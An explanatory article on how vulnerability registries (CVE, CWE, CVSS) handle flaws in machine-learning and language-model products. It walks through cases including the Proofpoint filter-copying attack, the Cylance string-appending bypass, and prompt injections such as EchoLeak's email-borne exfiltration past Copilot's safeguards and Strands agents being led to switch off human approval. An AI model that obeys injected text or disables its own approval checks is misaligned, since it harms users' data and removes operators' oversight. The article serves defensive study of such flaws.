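# Shared registries, taxonomies and identifiers for AI model flaws

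## How software flaws get shared names, and why AI models are harder to fit in

A vulnerability registry is a public list that gives each known software security hole a unique name. The largest is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), which the MITRE Corporation, an American non-profit, started in 1999 and runs under contract to the US government. A number such as CVE-2025-9086 lets a vendor's announcement, a scanner's output and an engineer's repair ticket all identify the same hole. AI systems fail in more ways than ordinary programs do. A chatbot may leak a user's files to a stranger, but it may also explain how to make a poison, or give worse answers to one group of people than to another. Researchers, companies and government agencies have tried both to fit such failures into CVE and to build separate registries for them.

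### Twelve names for one hole

In 1998 phf, a small web program for looking people up in a phone book, had a well-known hole that let strangers run commands on the server. *A Progress Report on the CVE Initiative*, by Martin, Christey and Baker, lists the names a dozen security organisations used for it. IBM's emergency response service used ERS-SVA-E01-1996:002.1, a research centre at Purdue University used http_escshellcmd, and the Bugtraq mailing list used "PHF Attacks–fun and games for the whole family". An administrator with two scanners could not tell from the names whether both checked for the hole. To repair it, the administrator then had to work out what the software's supplier called it.

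MITRE met the problem when it wanted to combine results from the many vendors' tools protecting its own network in one database. *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities* (Mann and Christey, 1999) describes trying to count the security holes in NFS, a system for sharing files between computers. One scanner ran 13 checks for NFS problems, one database returned 20 entries and another returned 4. Working out how many distinct holes these covered meant reading every description and matching them by hand. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) explains that matching N databases directly to one another takes on the order of N² mappings, while matching each of them to one shared list takes N. For the twelve organisations that had named phf, that means 66 mappings rather than 12.

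The shared list was deliberately minimal. An entry needed only a number and enough description for an expert to tell one vulnerability from another. Mann and Christey wanted the list to be a "logical bridge" between databases, whose maintainers could still classify and rate vulnerabilities however they liked. They argued against waiting for a good classification and cited chemistry as a precedent. Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than eighty years before Mendeleev arranged the elements in a table.

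A list of vulnerabilities still needs a level of detail. Zoologists can count bears, grizzly bears or Kodiak bears, and they know which they are counting, but there was no such convention for what counted as one vulnerability. Mann and Christey chose a level narrower than a kind of mistake and broader than each individual fault in each program. They could do this because existing security tools already worked at roughly that level.

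According to the CVE Program's *History*, CVE launched publicly in September 1999 with 321 entries. In the early years, an editorial board discussed and voted on candidates. Today, organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) assign most CVE IDs, each within an agreed scope. Rijo's *CVE* (2026) reports more than 530 CNAs. Strix's *CVE Vulnerability Database* held 424,017 records in autumn 2026, and Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* lists 17,223 new ones in November 2026, up from 3,009 in November 2025.

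### One bug from report to patch

An ordinary bug in curl, a free program that fetches data from web addresses, shows how the parts fit together. A website can mark a cookie, the small piece of data that keeps a user logged in, as secure, which should stop an unencrypted site from replacing it. According to curl's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), a mistake in the code that compares cookie paths made curl read past the end of a block of memory. Depending on the data there, curl either crashed or could let the unencrypted site overwrite the secure cookie.

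Big Sleep, Google's AI system for finding bugs, reported the curl bug on 11 August 2025. The curl project is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), so it could assign the bug's ID itself. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the CNA with the most appropriate scope the first chance to assign an ID. This CNA is often the product's supplier. If the supplier is not a CNA, MITRE acts as the authority of last resort.

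curl reserved CVE-2025-9086 on 16 August. A reserved ID is a number with nothing public behind it yet, which people can write into their drafts while they prepare a fix. Stenberg's *[SECURITY ADVISORY] curl* (2025) gives the next dates: the project contacted a mailing list for operating-system distributors on 5 September, then released the repaired version, 8.16.0, together with its advisory on 10 September. This order of events, in which those who can fix a flaw hear of it before the public does, goes by the name of coordinated disclosure.

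The CVE Record, the structured public entry behind the number, appeared on 12 September. MITRE's *CVE-2025-9086* lists the affected versions as 8.13.0 to 8.15.0 and identifies the source code changes that introduced and removed the bug. The emailed advisory, *Out of bounds read for cookie path*, had given a much longer range, starting at 7.31.0. The project corrected these facts without changing the CVE number.

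CVE gives a flaw a name, and two other systems describe its type and severity. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of types of mistake, and curl filed its bug under CWE-125, "Out-of-bounds Read". The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as how complex the attack is and what access the attacker needs beforehand. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high, and scores of 9.0 or above are critical. People who use the same name for a flaw can still disagree about its severity. The curl project rated this bug low in its own advisory, while a ticket at the Fedora operating system marked it medium.

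In the United States, much of this description comes from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), a service of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, analysts read the public references, assign a CWE type, add a CVSS score if the record lacks one, and list the affected products in a standard form that programs can read. A second analyst checks the result. This work can be finished long after the flaw is named. The curl record reached the NVD about an hour after publication, but OpenCVE's *Out of bounds read for cookie path* (2025), a public copy of the data, still showed it as "Awaiting Analysis" in early November. A later OpenCVE copy lists it as "Analyzed".

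Since April 2026, NIST has done this work only for security flaws that attackers are known to be using and for flaws in software that is critical or that federal agencies run. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the other records remain in the database, labeled "Not Scheduled", without automatic scores or product data.

Scanners depend on that product data because they list the software on a machine and compare names and versions with the affected ranges. Docker, for example, offers a tool that shows users which of their software images contain the flaw with a given CVE ID. Users often get the patch from a distributor instead of the original project. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9086 curl* (2025) tracks the repair in Fedora 42, from the opening of a ticket on 12 September to its closing on 20 September. Fedora patched its existing copy, version 8.11.1, instead of moving to 8.16.0. Version 8.11.1 is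 inside the range curl first announced but outside the corrected one, so Fedora may have patched a copy that never had the bug.

### Five things a registry may list

CVE lists vulnerabilities. Registries for AI list several other kinds of thing as well, and everyday speech runs them together.

| Term | What it means | AI example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerability | A weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability | CVE-2023-29374: LangChain, a toolkit for building on language models, could run harmful code that an attacker's prompt got the model to write |
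| Weakness | A general type of mistake that can give rise to many vulnerabilities | Running a model's output as program code without checking it |
| Technique | A method an attacker uses, whichever product it is used against | Prompt injection: supplying untrusted text that a model-based product treats as instructions |
| Incident | An event in which harm, loss or a policy violation actually occurred | An attacker gets an AI assistant to hand over a company's passwords one afternoon |
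| Flaw | Any condition or behaviour of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm | A model that its maker calls unbiased gives worse results for a group that nobody tested |

Computer security has traditionally been concerned with confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can alter it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). The biased model in the last row threatens none of these, and no attacker is involved. For this reason, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, proposed "flaw" as a technical term for any unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. This definition relies on documentation, so if a developer has written down neither intent nor scope, someone reporting a flaw has little to compare the behaviour against. The wider definition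 in the table also counts implied policies. Under either definition, a flaw can exist before it has hurt anyone, whereas an incident is an event that happened at a particular time.

### What is different about a language model

Much of an AI product is ordinary software, which CVE handles easily. Cattell and colleagues point to CVE Records for PyTorch and TensorFlow, two widely used libraries for building models. A bad memory read in such a library is the same kind of flaw as the bug in curl. Flaws in the model itself are harder to fit into CVE.

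A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, adjusted during training to predict text. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The surrounding program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one attempt and dangerous instructions on the next. If a model fails with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A model that fails one time in a hundred has a 37% chance of showing no failure in a hundred attempts. So a developer who cannot reproduce a reported failure has learned fairly little, and the reporter's single screenshot shows only that the failure rate is above zero.

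A given error rate may or may not amount to a flaw, because everyone expects a model to make some errors. Cattell and colleagues give the example of a spam filter. A report that one unwanted email got through is almost useless to the vendor, and even thousands of missed emails may only call for more training data. A simple method for getting any email past the filter, however, is worth reporting. Some outputs are at the other extreme, and a developer would find them unacceptable even once. They offer no general rule for cases between these extremes, and say that each one takes judgement.

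Flaws in language models are harder to trace to a specific mistake than flaws in other software, though both can have unpredictable effects. The effect of the curl bug depended on the contents of neighbouring memory, which the attacker could neither control nor guess. But its cause was a faulty comparison in the code, and the project could identify the exact change that introduced it. A language model's weights contain no equivalent faulty line. The model produces a harmful answer through arithmetic over a huge number of weights, most of which also contribute to harmless answers. Developers can sometimes trace a behaviour to part of a model or to a batch of training data, but they generally cannot find the mistake in the weights and correct it. According to Cattell and colleagues, the remedy may be to retrain the model, change its architecture or redefine what it is for. It is also harder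 to tell whether two reports describe the same problem, because bad answers to two different prompts may share a cause or be unrelated, and developers cannot compare them by tracing each to a piece of code.

Version numbers also cause a more practical problem. Anyone can still download curl 8.15.0 and reproduce its flaws. But most people use a language model through a website or programming interface on the developer's own servers, where the developer can replace the weights, the hidden instructions or the filters around the model without announcing it. Cattell and colleagues note that users often cannot see which version they are using, and once the developer has fixed a problem, outsiders cannot reproduce it. Other software that runs only on its maker's servers has the same drawback, and CVE Records for it existed in 2024 but were rare. Models with downloadable weights largely avoid the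 problem, since a saved copy does not change.

Finally, repairs to AI models tend to be partial. Suppose that a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse, works in 40 of 100 attempts. The developer trains the model on more examples of refusing, and the attack success rate, the share of attempts that succeed under stated conditions, falls to 2%. That is a large improvement against someone who stumbles on the prompt once, but an attacker who can try 100 times still has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent, and a reworded prompt may work more often. Ordinary patches can be incomplete too, but curl 8.16.0 does not still make the old comparison in 2% of runs. Its CVE Record marks each version as "affected" or "unaffected", and neither word accurately describes a model whose attack success rate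 fell from 40% to 2%.

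## The 2019 email-filter case: the first CVE for a machine-learning model

Cattell and colleagues describe CVE-2019-20634 as the first CVE issued for a problem that a machine-learning model caused. It concerns a spam filter made by Proofpoint, an email security company. Two researchers built a copy of the filter's model in 2019. About seven weeks before they published, two other researchers revealed an easy way to bypass Cylance, a malware detector that also used machine learning. That flaw never received a CVE ID, and it is hard to find a principle that explains the difference. The Proofpoint record may not be the first of its kind, since an Apple record about face recognition came out three months earlier.

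### Copying a filter from its scores

Proofpoint's filter could add a line called X-Proofpoint-Spam-Details to an email's headers, the technical data that mail programs usually hide. The line contained scores from the filter's calculations, which customers used to see how the filter had rated a message. Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) explains how outsiders could see the scores too. An outsider emails a nonexistent address at a company that uses the filter. The filter scores the email and passes it to the company's mail server, which cannot deliver it and sends back a bounce message with the scores attached.

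Will Pearce and Nick Landers collected sets of scored emails and used them to train their own model. They presented the work at DerbyCon, a security conference, and released the code as Proof Pudding. *Proofpoint Functional Extraction* (2019), their introduction to the code, describes the result as a "copy-cat model for abuse".

The scores mattered because they revealed much more than the filter's decisions did. In a very simple filter, each word might add a fixed amount to an email's spam score, with anything above 50 blocked. If an attacker sends an email that scores 80, deletes one word and resends it for a score of 74, they learn that the word added 6 points. Without the scores, they would have seen two blocked emails and learned almost nothing. Real filters combine words in more complicated ways, so the attacker trains a model on many emails and their scores until it predicts the scores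 well, which doesn't require the original model's weights. The attacker can then test any number of wordings on this copy without the target noticing, and send only the ones that score low. Cattell and colleagues point out, though, that a useful copy requires a great many examples of both good and bad emails, along with their scores.

Proofpoint disputed how much an attacker would gain. The researchers had modelled an interim score inside a spam engine called MLX, and the product did not use that score directly to block anything. Most customers also ran a second engine, which updated its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient. These are good reasons to doubt that an email that scored well on the copy would reliably be delivered.

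Proofpoint recommended a setting that rejects mail for non-existent addresses before it reaches the customer's mail server, so that no bounce message reveals the scores. Customers could also stop adding the header. Without changing the model, these measures keep attackers from collecting new data, but a copy that someone had already trained would stay useful until the real filter had changed enough to differ from it.

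### What the Proofpoint record names

MITRE assigned the CVE ID and published the record on 30 March 2020, more than six months after the researchers released their code. The vendor, product, version and problem-type fields in MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* all contain "n/a". The product's name appears only in the written description, where scanners cannot reliably use it. The description mentions the leaked scores and the copycat model, but not MLX, the engine that produced the scores.

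The description gives the affected range as "through 2019-09-08", which is a date rather than a version number. *Proof-Pudding*, an entry in the public code-repository index Ecosyste.ms, shows that the researchers created their repository at 01:51 UTC on 9 September, when it was still the evening of 8 September in the United States. The date therefore most likely marks when the research became public, not when Proofpoint fixed anything. *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from the Spanish cybersecurity institute INCIBE, nevertheless treats the date as a version number and lists every version of Email Protection up to and including "2019-09-08" as affected.

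Proofpoint's response lists all versions as affected. A customer who updated the filter in October 2019 could conclude from the CVE Record that the problem was gone, while their own mail server was still sending scores to strangers. The customer needed to check how the mail system handled invalid addresses, which a version number does not show.

The type and severity are not much more helpful. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) files the flaw under CWE-697, "Incorrect Comparison", although nothing in the description involves a faulty comparison. The CVSS score of 3.7 (low) counts a small loss of confidentiality and no loss of integrity, so it reflects the leaked scores but not the malicious emails an attacker might get past the filter.

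### A malware detector with no CVE ID

Cylance, which belonged to BlackBerry, sold an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge whether a program was malicious. In a project that took about a week, Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber found that the network relied heavily on the text inside a file and was strongly biased in favour of one particular game. They could make Cylance rate a malicious program as harmless by adding selected text strings to the end of it. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

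Skylight published on 18 July 2019 without warning Cylance first. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the pair "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". Three days after publication, Cylance called it a vulnerability but denied that the bypass was universal (BlackBerry, 2019). It also announced a remedy that, unlike Proofpoint's, altered the model. The company made the program that reads files detect tampering, strengthened the model against features that carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

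CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, published a note on 1 August under its own number, VU#489481. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) gives the bypass's reported success rate as about 85% of the malicious files tested, compared with 50% in Cylance's internal tests. Both rates are shares of files, not of repeated attempts. A malware classifier, unlike a chatbot, normally gives the same answer to the same input, so a file that gets past it once will keep getting past until someone changes the model or the software around it.

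CERT/CC expected the patch to stop the strings Skylight had used, but thought the remaining features "almost certainly" left enough room for tampering. The Cylance flaw was one instance of a broader weakness in machine learning, and CERT/CC did not expect an easy solution.

The note lists the product as affected "prior to July 21, 2019". This date is more useful than Proofpoint's because Cylance sent out its patch automatically, so any copy that had connected to its servers since then should have received it. The date may be slightly too early, though, because on 21 July BlackBerry had fixed only the scoring on its own servers, and the new software for customers' computers was due "in the next few days".

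The note lists "None" under "CVE IDs", without a reason. Other organisations gave the flaw their own numbers. Positive Technologies' *PT-2019-3396 · Cylance · Cylanceprotect* (2019) rates it 7.6 (high) and lists no affected versions or fix, although Cylance had issued a fix. AVID (2023), the community-run AI Vulnerability Database, calls it AVID-2023-V004 and cites Skylight's blog post but not the CERT/CC note. A reader who starts from one of these entries has to work out that the others concern the same flaw, much as administrators did with phf in 1998. AVID also numbered the Proofpoint case, but that entry cites the CVE ID, so a reader can easily connect the two identifiers.

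Even the official warnings differed. *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, says that an attacker could bypass detection. The version CISA first sent out, preserved in the *CERT mailing list archives*, made the much more serious claim that an attacker could "take control of an affected system".

### Whether the two decisions are consistent

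Under the CVE Program's 2020 rules, the Cylance flaw had a stronger case for a CVE ID than the Proofpoint flaw. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) quotes a rule that CVE Numbering Authorities, of which CERT/CC was one, must treat an issue as a vulnerability if the product's owner considers it one. BlackBerry, which owned Cylance, had repeatedly called the flaw a vulnerability. The consequences also look worse for Cylance, because its product was supposed to stop malicious programs, while Proofpoint's MLX engine only filtered spam. The quoted rules are newer than the Cylance note, so they do not prove that CERT/CC made a mistake in 2019, but they would have supported assigning a CVE ID afterwards.

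The best defence of treating the two cases differently is how Cattell and colleagues classify them. They place Proof Pudding among infrastructure reports, which mostly concern the components around a model, and Cylance among failures of model design. On this view, Proofpoint had an ordinary information leak, which it could close by changing a setting, and CVE has always numbered leaks. Cylance's problem was in what its network had learned. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the Proofpoint record harder to call the first CVE for a machine-learning model, because Proofpoint's model needed no repair. There is also no sign that anyone applied this distinction at the time. MITRE numbered the Proofpoint flaw and CERT/CC wrote up the Cylance one, and perhaps nobody asked for a CVE ID for Cylance.

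In March 2020, Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who wrote the Cylance note, published a more general CERT/CC note, VU#425163, with two colleagues. It covers neural networks trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights step by step to reduce its errors. The note warns that an attacker who can interact with such a network can always fool it. It lists no vendor and no CVE ID.

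Spring and colleagues then checked VU#425163 against the CVE rules one at a time and found that it qualified. Under the rules, it needed a single CVE ID covering every product that trained a network by gradient descent, since nobody knew a secure way to use the method. Several people at CERT/CC disagreed because they thought it was a weakness, which belongs in CWE. They pointed out that nobody owns gradient descent, that attackers cannot reach every model trained with it, and that many organisations must promptly fix any flaw with a CVE ID, but this one had no real fix. None of these objections applies well to Cylance, because BlackBerry owned the model, attackers could submit files to it by design, and a partial patch existed.

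The paper also considers CVE IDs for individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt whose printed pattern hid the wearer from two popular models for detecting people in images. Spring and colleagues think a trained model is "fairly clearly a product", and some models stay in use for years. But developers had retrained and rebuilt these two many times, and it was unclear which versions should share an ID. Every trained model known at the time was also vulnerable to an attacker who understood its defences, so every release would have had at least one unresolved CVE ID. The paper makes no firm recommendation. The CVE Program later debated whether to assign IDs to models at all.

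### Later CVE IDs for what a model does

Spring and colleagues noticed that a trained model might already have received a CVE ID. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists CVE-2019-8760, a flaw in Face ID, the iPhone's facial recognition system, that let a three-dimensional model built to look like the owner unlock the phone. Apple says only that it fixed the flaw by improving Face ID's machine learning models. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) gives the publication date as 18 December 2019, over three months before the Proofpoint record. CVE-2019-8760 is also a better example of a CVE for a model's behaviour, since the model accepted a face it should have rejected and the repair changed the model.

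Apple has since assigned two CVE numbers to what looks like the same failure. MITRE's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021) covers a lookalike model of a user's face that could unlock Face ID until iOS 15, and OffSeq's *CVE-2023-41069* gives a nearly identical description of a flaw fixed in iOS 17. In both cases Apple improved its "anti-spoofing models". Anyone can tell from the iOS version whether a phone has each fix. A phone with iOS 16, for example, has the first but lacks the second. But it is unclear from the descriptions how the two flaws differ. Someone may have found a new way to build a fake face, or the old way may have kept working some of the time.

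Microsoft's Windows Hello, which can also log people in by face, received a similar record, CVE-2025-26644, in April 2025. GCVE's *CWE-1039* lists it under the weakness type for recognition systems that cannot cope with inputs made to fool them. This type is an unreliable guide to CVE IDs about model behaviour, even though it is the obvious place to look. The same page lists a Cisco flaw in the handling of FTP, an old file-transfer method, and the flaw's description does not mention machine learning. The Proofpoint record and the first Face ID record are both filed under other types.

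So CVE IDs exist for the behaviour of a model itself. In the Apple and Microsoft cases, the model was part of a product with version numbers, and its mistake let an intruder through a login. A chatbot that gives dangerous advice doesn't fit this pattern well, because nobody has broken into anything. Recent CVE IDs in *AI Security Advisory*, a list from HiddenLayer, a company that looks for flaws in AI products, concern the software around the model. One from September 2026 covers Mistral Vibe, an AI tool that could read files outside its permitted folder if a command put the file's location in quotation marks. The developer can fix that by correcting the code that checks locations, without retraining the model.

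## Prompt injection in AI products: what the CVE records say

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and any documents as one stretch of text. If a document contains an instruction, the model may follow it as if the user or developer had written it. The harm depends mostly on what the program around the model lets it do, such as reading private files or running code. Suppliers have assigned CVE IDs to many such flaws. Four of these CVE records, from Microsoft, GitLab and Amazon, show how much a reader can learn from them.

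### An email that could empty a company's files

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a stranger could make it leak confidential material by sending an employee one email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack, which was named in Aim's report. The email contained instructions worded like an ordinary business request. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put confidential details into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's program fetched the image automatically, without a click, and this request sent the details to the attacker.

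The attack got past Microsoft's three safeguards: a classifier that checked incoming text for prompt injection, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of approved websites that images could come from. Only the classifier had to interpret the meaning of text. The other two failed because of ordinary software mistakes. The filter missed one way of writing a link, and a Microsoft service on the approved list would fetch other addresses on request.

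Aim reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft finished fixing its servers in May. The CVE Record and Aim's research came out on 11 June 2025. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft had seen no evidence that attackers had used the flaw.

The record for CVE-2025-32711, which GCVE (2025) reproduces in full, has a one-sentence description that attributes the leak to "Ai command injection in M365 Copilot" and does not mention emails, images or links. It lists the product as Microsoft 365 Copilot, names no model or filter, and gives the affected version as a hyphen. The record is tagged "exclusively-hosted-service", which explains the hyphen, since Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers and customers have no version number to check.

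Microsoft could still have given a date, as CERT/CC did for Cylance. The record marks Copilot as affected but doesn't show when it stopped being affected. The only signs of a repair are a "patch" label on a link and an abbreviation inside the severity score. In November 2026, a year and a half after Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) still estimated about a 7% chance that attackers would exploit it in the next 30 days. That was higher than its estimate for 94% of flaws.

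Nothing public shows that Microsoft changed the model. According to Reddy and Gujral, Copilot now strips this kind of link and embedded images from outside content, and Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. Both changes limit what reaches the model, but it can presumably still treat a sentence in an email as an instruction, so an attack that gets data out by another route would need a new CVE ID.

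### A private discussion on GitLab

GitLab is a platform where programmers store code and discuss bugs and tasks in threads called issues, some of which are private. MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025) describes CVE-2024-3303, a flaw that let an attacker use prompt injection to obtain the contents of a private issue. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, the earliest starting at 16.0, and gives 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 as the versions to upgrade to. An administrator can check an installed copy against these version numbers, as with curl.

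It is much harder to find out what went wrong. The record omits the AI feature and the model behind it, and its only information about the repair is an instruction to upgrade. It links to GitLab's own bug report and to one on HackerOne, a site through which companies reward people who find flaws, but readers needed special permission to open either report when the record came out. GitLab may have rewritten some code, reworded the developer's instructions or switched to another model. It had time to do any of these, since it reserved the ID in April 2024 and published the record ten months later.

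GitLab gave a better explanation in October 2026 for CVE-2026-96893, which GCVE lists under *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The flaw let a logged-in user insert text into an AI agent's instructions and potentially run commands that appeared to come from someone else. The description is still brief, but it places the mistake in the step that builds the AI's conversation context, which is software that someone could inspect and correct.

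### Turning off the request for permission

Strands Agents is an Amazon toolkit for building AI agents, which are models that can use other programs as tools. One of the tools, python_repl, runs code on the agent's computer and first asks a human operator for approval, unless a setting turns approval off. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026), a second tool, which calls several others at once, let the model pass this setting to python_repl. An attacker who got malicious text in front of the model could therefore make it skip approval and run the attacker's code.

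Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 of the tools package by making python_repl read the setting only from an environment variable, which the operator sets outside the conversation. The fix required no changes to the models that developers choose to connect to Strands.

This is the clearest of the four cases, and the repair shows why CVE can handle some prompt injection well. Suppose the attack worked in 30% of attempts with one model and 90% with another. After the update, either model may still follow the malicious text and try to turn off the approval step, but the tool ignores the attempt, so this route works 0% of the time with both. "Unaffected" is therefore accurate for version 0.8.5, though it would not be after a partial repair to a model.

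Amazon had assigned a CVE ID to a very similar flaw three weeks earlier. AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool that runs operating system commands, where the model could turn off the approval step directly. Version 0.8.0 fixed it. A third flaw, CVE-2026-115415, followed in October. It was in a tool that normally hides passwords and access keys, and a crafted prompt could switch the hiding off. All three flaws come from the same design mistake of letting the model control a setting that restrained it. Separate CVE IDs still make sense because each flaw was in a different tool and had its own fix. An administrator who installed 0.8.0 in August had fixed CVE-2026-18733 but still had the other two flaws.

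### A coding assistant whose record names models

Kiro Web is an Amazon service in which an AI agent writes code in a development environment that Amazon hosts. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, includes the service's record, CVE-2026-136267, published on 25 November 2026. If the agent repeated an attacker's crafted content back to the user, Kiro Web could mishandle it and run the attacker's commands in the user's environment.

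Unusually, the description names the models involved. The flaw required agents "running specific models such as" DeepSeek v3.2, GLM-5, MiniMax M2.1 and M2.5, or Qwen3-coder-next. Amazon doesn't explain why, though perhaps these models copied the crafted content more faithfully than others. The words "such as" leave open whether other models had the same problem. The models appear only in the description. The product field lists just Kiro Web, so someone searching it for Qwen3-coder-next would miss the record.

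The affected range runs from 18 May to 30 October 2026. These dates are far more useful than Microsoft's hyphen because customers can check whether they used the service in that period. In the record's description, the flaw ends "before" 30 October, but the structured field includes that date. Amazon reports only that it "has addressed this issue" and that customers need do nothing. The record attributes the flaw to the way Kiro Web processed content, so Amazon probably repaired that code. It could also have withdrawn or replaced some of the models, which would have changed the agents' behaviour without altering any model's weights.

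The Kiro Web record also lacks the hosted-service tag that the EchoLeak record has. Anyone using that tag to count flaws in online AI services would miss the Kiro Web flaw.

### Types for prompts and for answers

The CWE list has a type for prompt injection, CWE-1427. It applies when a product builds prompts from outside data in a way that prevents the model from telling user input from the developer's directives. Two volunteers submitted versions of the idea in March and August 2023, and Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted the entry itself in June 2024. According to Cisco, a working group on AI reviews such proposals in a public code repository before the CWE programme publishes an entry. The group gave feedback on this one in September 2024, eighteen months after the first submission.

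The name of CWE-1427 is broader than its guidance. According to the entry, a different type might be needed when a product builds its prompt from an untrustworthy outside source, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", or when the core concern is a jailbreak. In indirect prompt injection, the malicious text is inside something the model reads, such as an email or web page. EchoLeak is an example, as are many of the attacks that worry companies most. Suppliers and researchers have not followed this guidance consistently. The records for two agents, Vibe-Trading and LangAlpha, have "Indirect Prompt Injection" in their titles but CWE-1427 as their only type.

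EchoLeak's type was CWE-77, command injection, in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record last modified that August. The current record has CWE-74, a broader type that covers most kinds of injection. The change moved EchoLeak further from the prompt-injection type, CWE-1427, which is a narrower type within CWE-77. There is a case for CWE-74, since it concerns output that causes trouble in the next program to use it, as Copilot's answer did. But a search for CWE-1427 does not find EchoLeak, the best-known prompt injection in a commercial product.

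GitLab's classifications vary as well. It filed the private-issue leak under CWE-1427. NVD's *CVE-2025-6945 Detail* (2025) describes a later leak, in which hidden prompts in comments on proposed code changes exposed information from confidential issues. GitLab filed that one under CWE-77, then returned to CWE-1427 for the agent flaw of October 2026. Amazon described a flaw in the desktop version of Kiro without calling it prompt injection. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), crafted instructions could make a user's computer run an attacker's commands, but the stated cause is that the file-writing tool had too few restrictions. This description is reasonable because restricting the tool fixes the flaw.

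Few records cite CWE-1427, the type for flaws in LLM prompting, although the number is rising quickly. GCVE listed 19 in mid-October 2026, and CIRCL listed 32 in early December. At least two of the 32 look like mistakes, because neither seems to involve a language model. One concerns IBM i, an operating system that could load an attacker's code because a program did not specify which library to use. The other, from Johnson Controls, concerns an installer that looks for files in the wrong place. Both would fit CWE-427, the type for unsafe search paths, so somebody may have picked 1427 by accident.

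A companion type, CWE-1426, applies when a product uses a generative AI component and does not adequately check that the component's output fits the intended "security, content, or privacy policy". MITRE illustrates it with a graphical interface for ChatGPT that checked what users typed but not what the model returned, so harmful code in an answer could run in the user's web browser. EchoLeak fits this type about as well as it fits CWE-1427, because a better check of Copilot's answer would have removed the image.

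But MITRE labels *CWE-1426* "Discouraged", which means that nobody should use the type for actual vulnerabilities. One likely reason is that unchecked output is rarely the whole explanation. In the ChatGPT example, a programmer can see more precisely what to fix if the flaw is classified as cross-site scripting, the established type for running unwanted code in a browser. CWE-1426 also mentions a content policy, so it could cover an offensive answer, which is a flaw but not normally a vulnerability.

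Some suppliers use CWE-1426 anyway. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists three records, including one for a security feature bypass in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code. In another GCVE entry, the workplace chat program Mattermost did not limit which websites its AI plugin could contact, so an attacker could use prompt injection to take data from a server the victim could access. Prompt injections therefore appear under at least four types (CWE-74, CWE-77, CWE-1426 and CWE-1427), and a count based on any one of them would be far too low.

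In CWE 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, an entry can state at which stage of AI development a weakness arises, how to detect it there and how to reduce it. Earlier versions used the stages of ordinary software development, such as design and implementation, which did not always suit AI or hardware, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). CWE-1427, for example, can arise during "AI: Training" if the training does not account for malicious input, and testers can look for it during "AI: Prompting". For organisations whose tools need the old format, MITRE also released version 4.21, in which some of the new information may appear only as notes.

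These stages describe the type in general. A CVE Record cites only the type's number, so a reader who sees CWE-1427 on the Kiro Web record cannot tell whether that flaw arose in training, in the prompt or in the surrounding code.

Another AI entry, CWE-1434, covers unsafe settings for running a model, such as how much randomness to allow when it picks the next word. These settings can affect how often an attack works. CVE Find's *CWE-1434 Detail* reproduces a note that CVE had no clear examples as of CWE 4.18. According to the note, the weakness might be under-reported because reports focus on the damage and because outside researchers may not be able to see the settings.

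### Different scores for the same flaw

Organisations often answer the questions behind a CVSS score differently, and versions 3.1 and 4.0 use different calculations.

| Flaw | Scored by | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | Microsoft | 9.3 | – |
| EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) | NVD | 7.5 | – |
| GitLab private issue (CVE-2024-3303) | GitLab | 6.4 | – |
| GitLab private issue (CVE-2024-3303) | NVD | 5.7 | – |
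| Strands, running code (CVE-2026-78379) | Amazon | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| Kiro Web (CVE-2026-136267) | Amazon | 8.8 | 7.5 |

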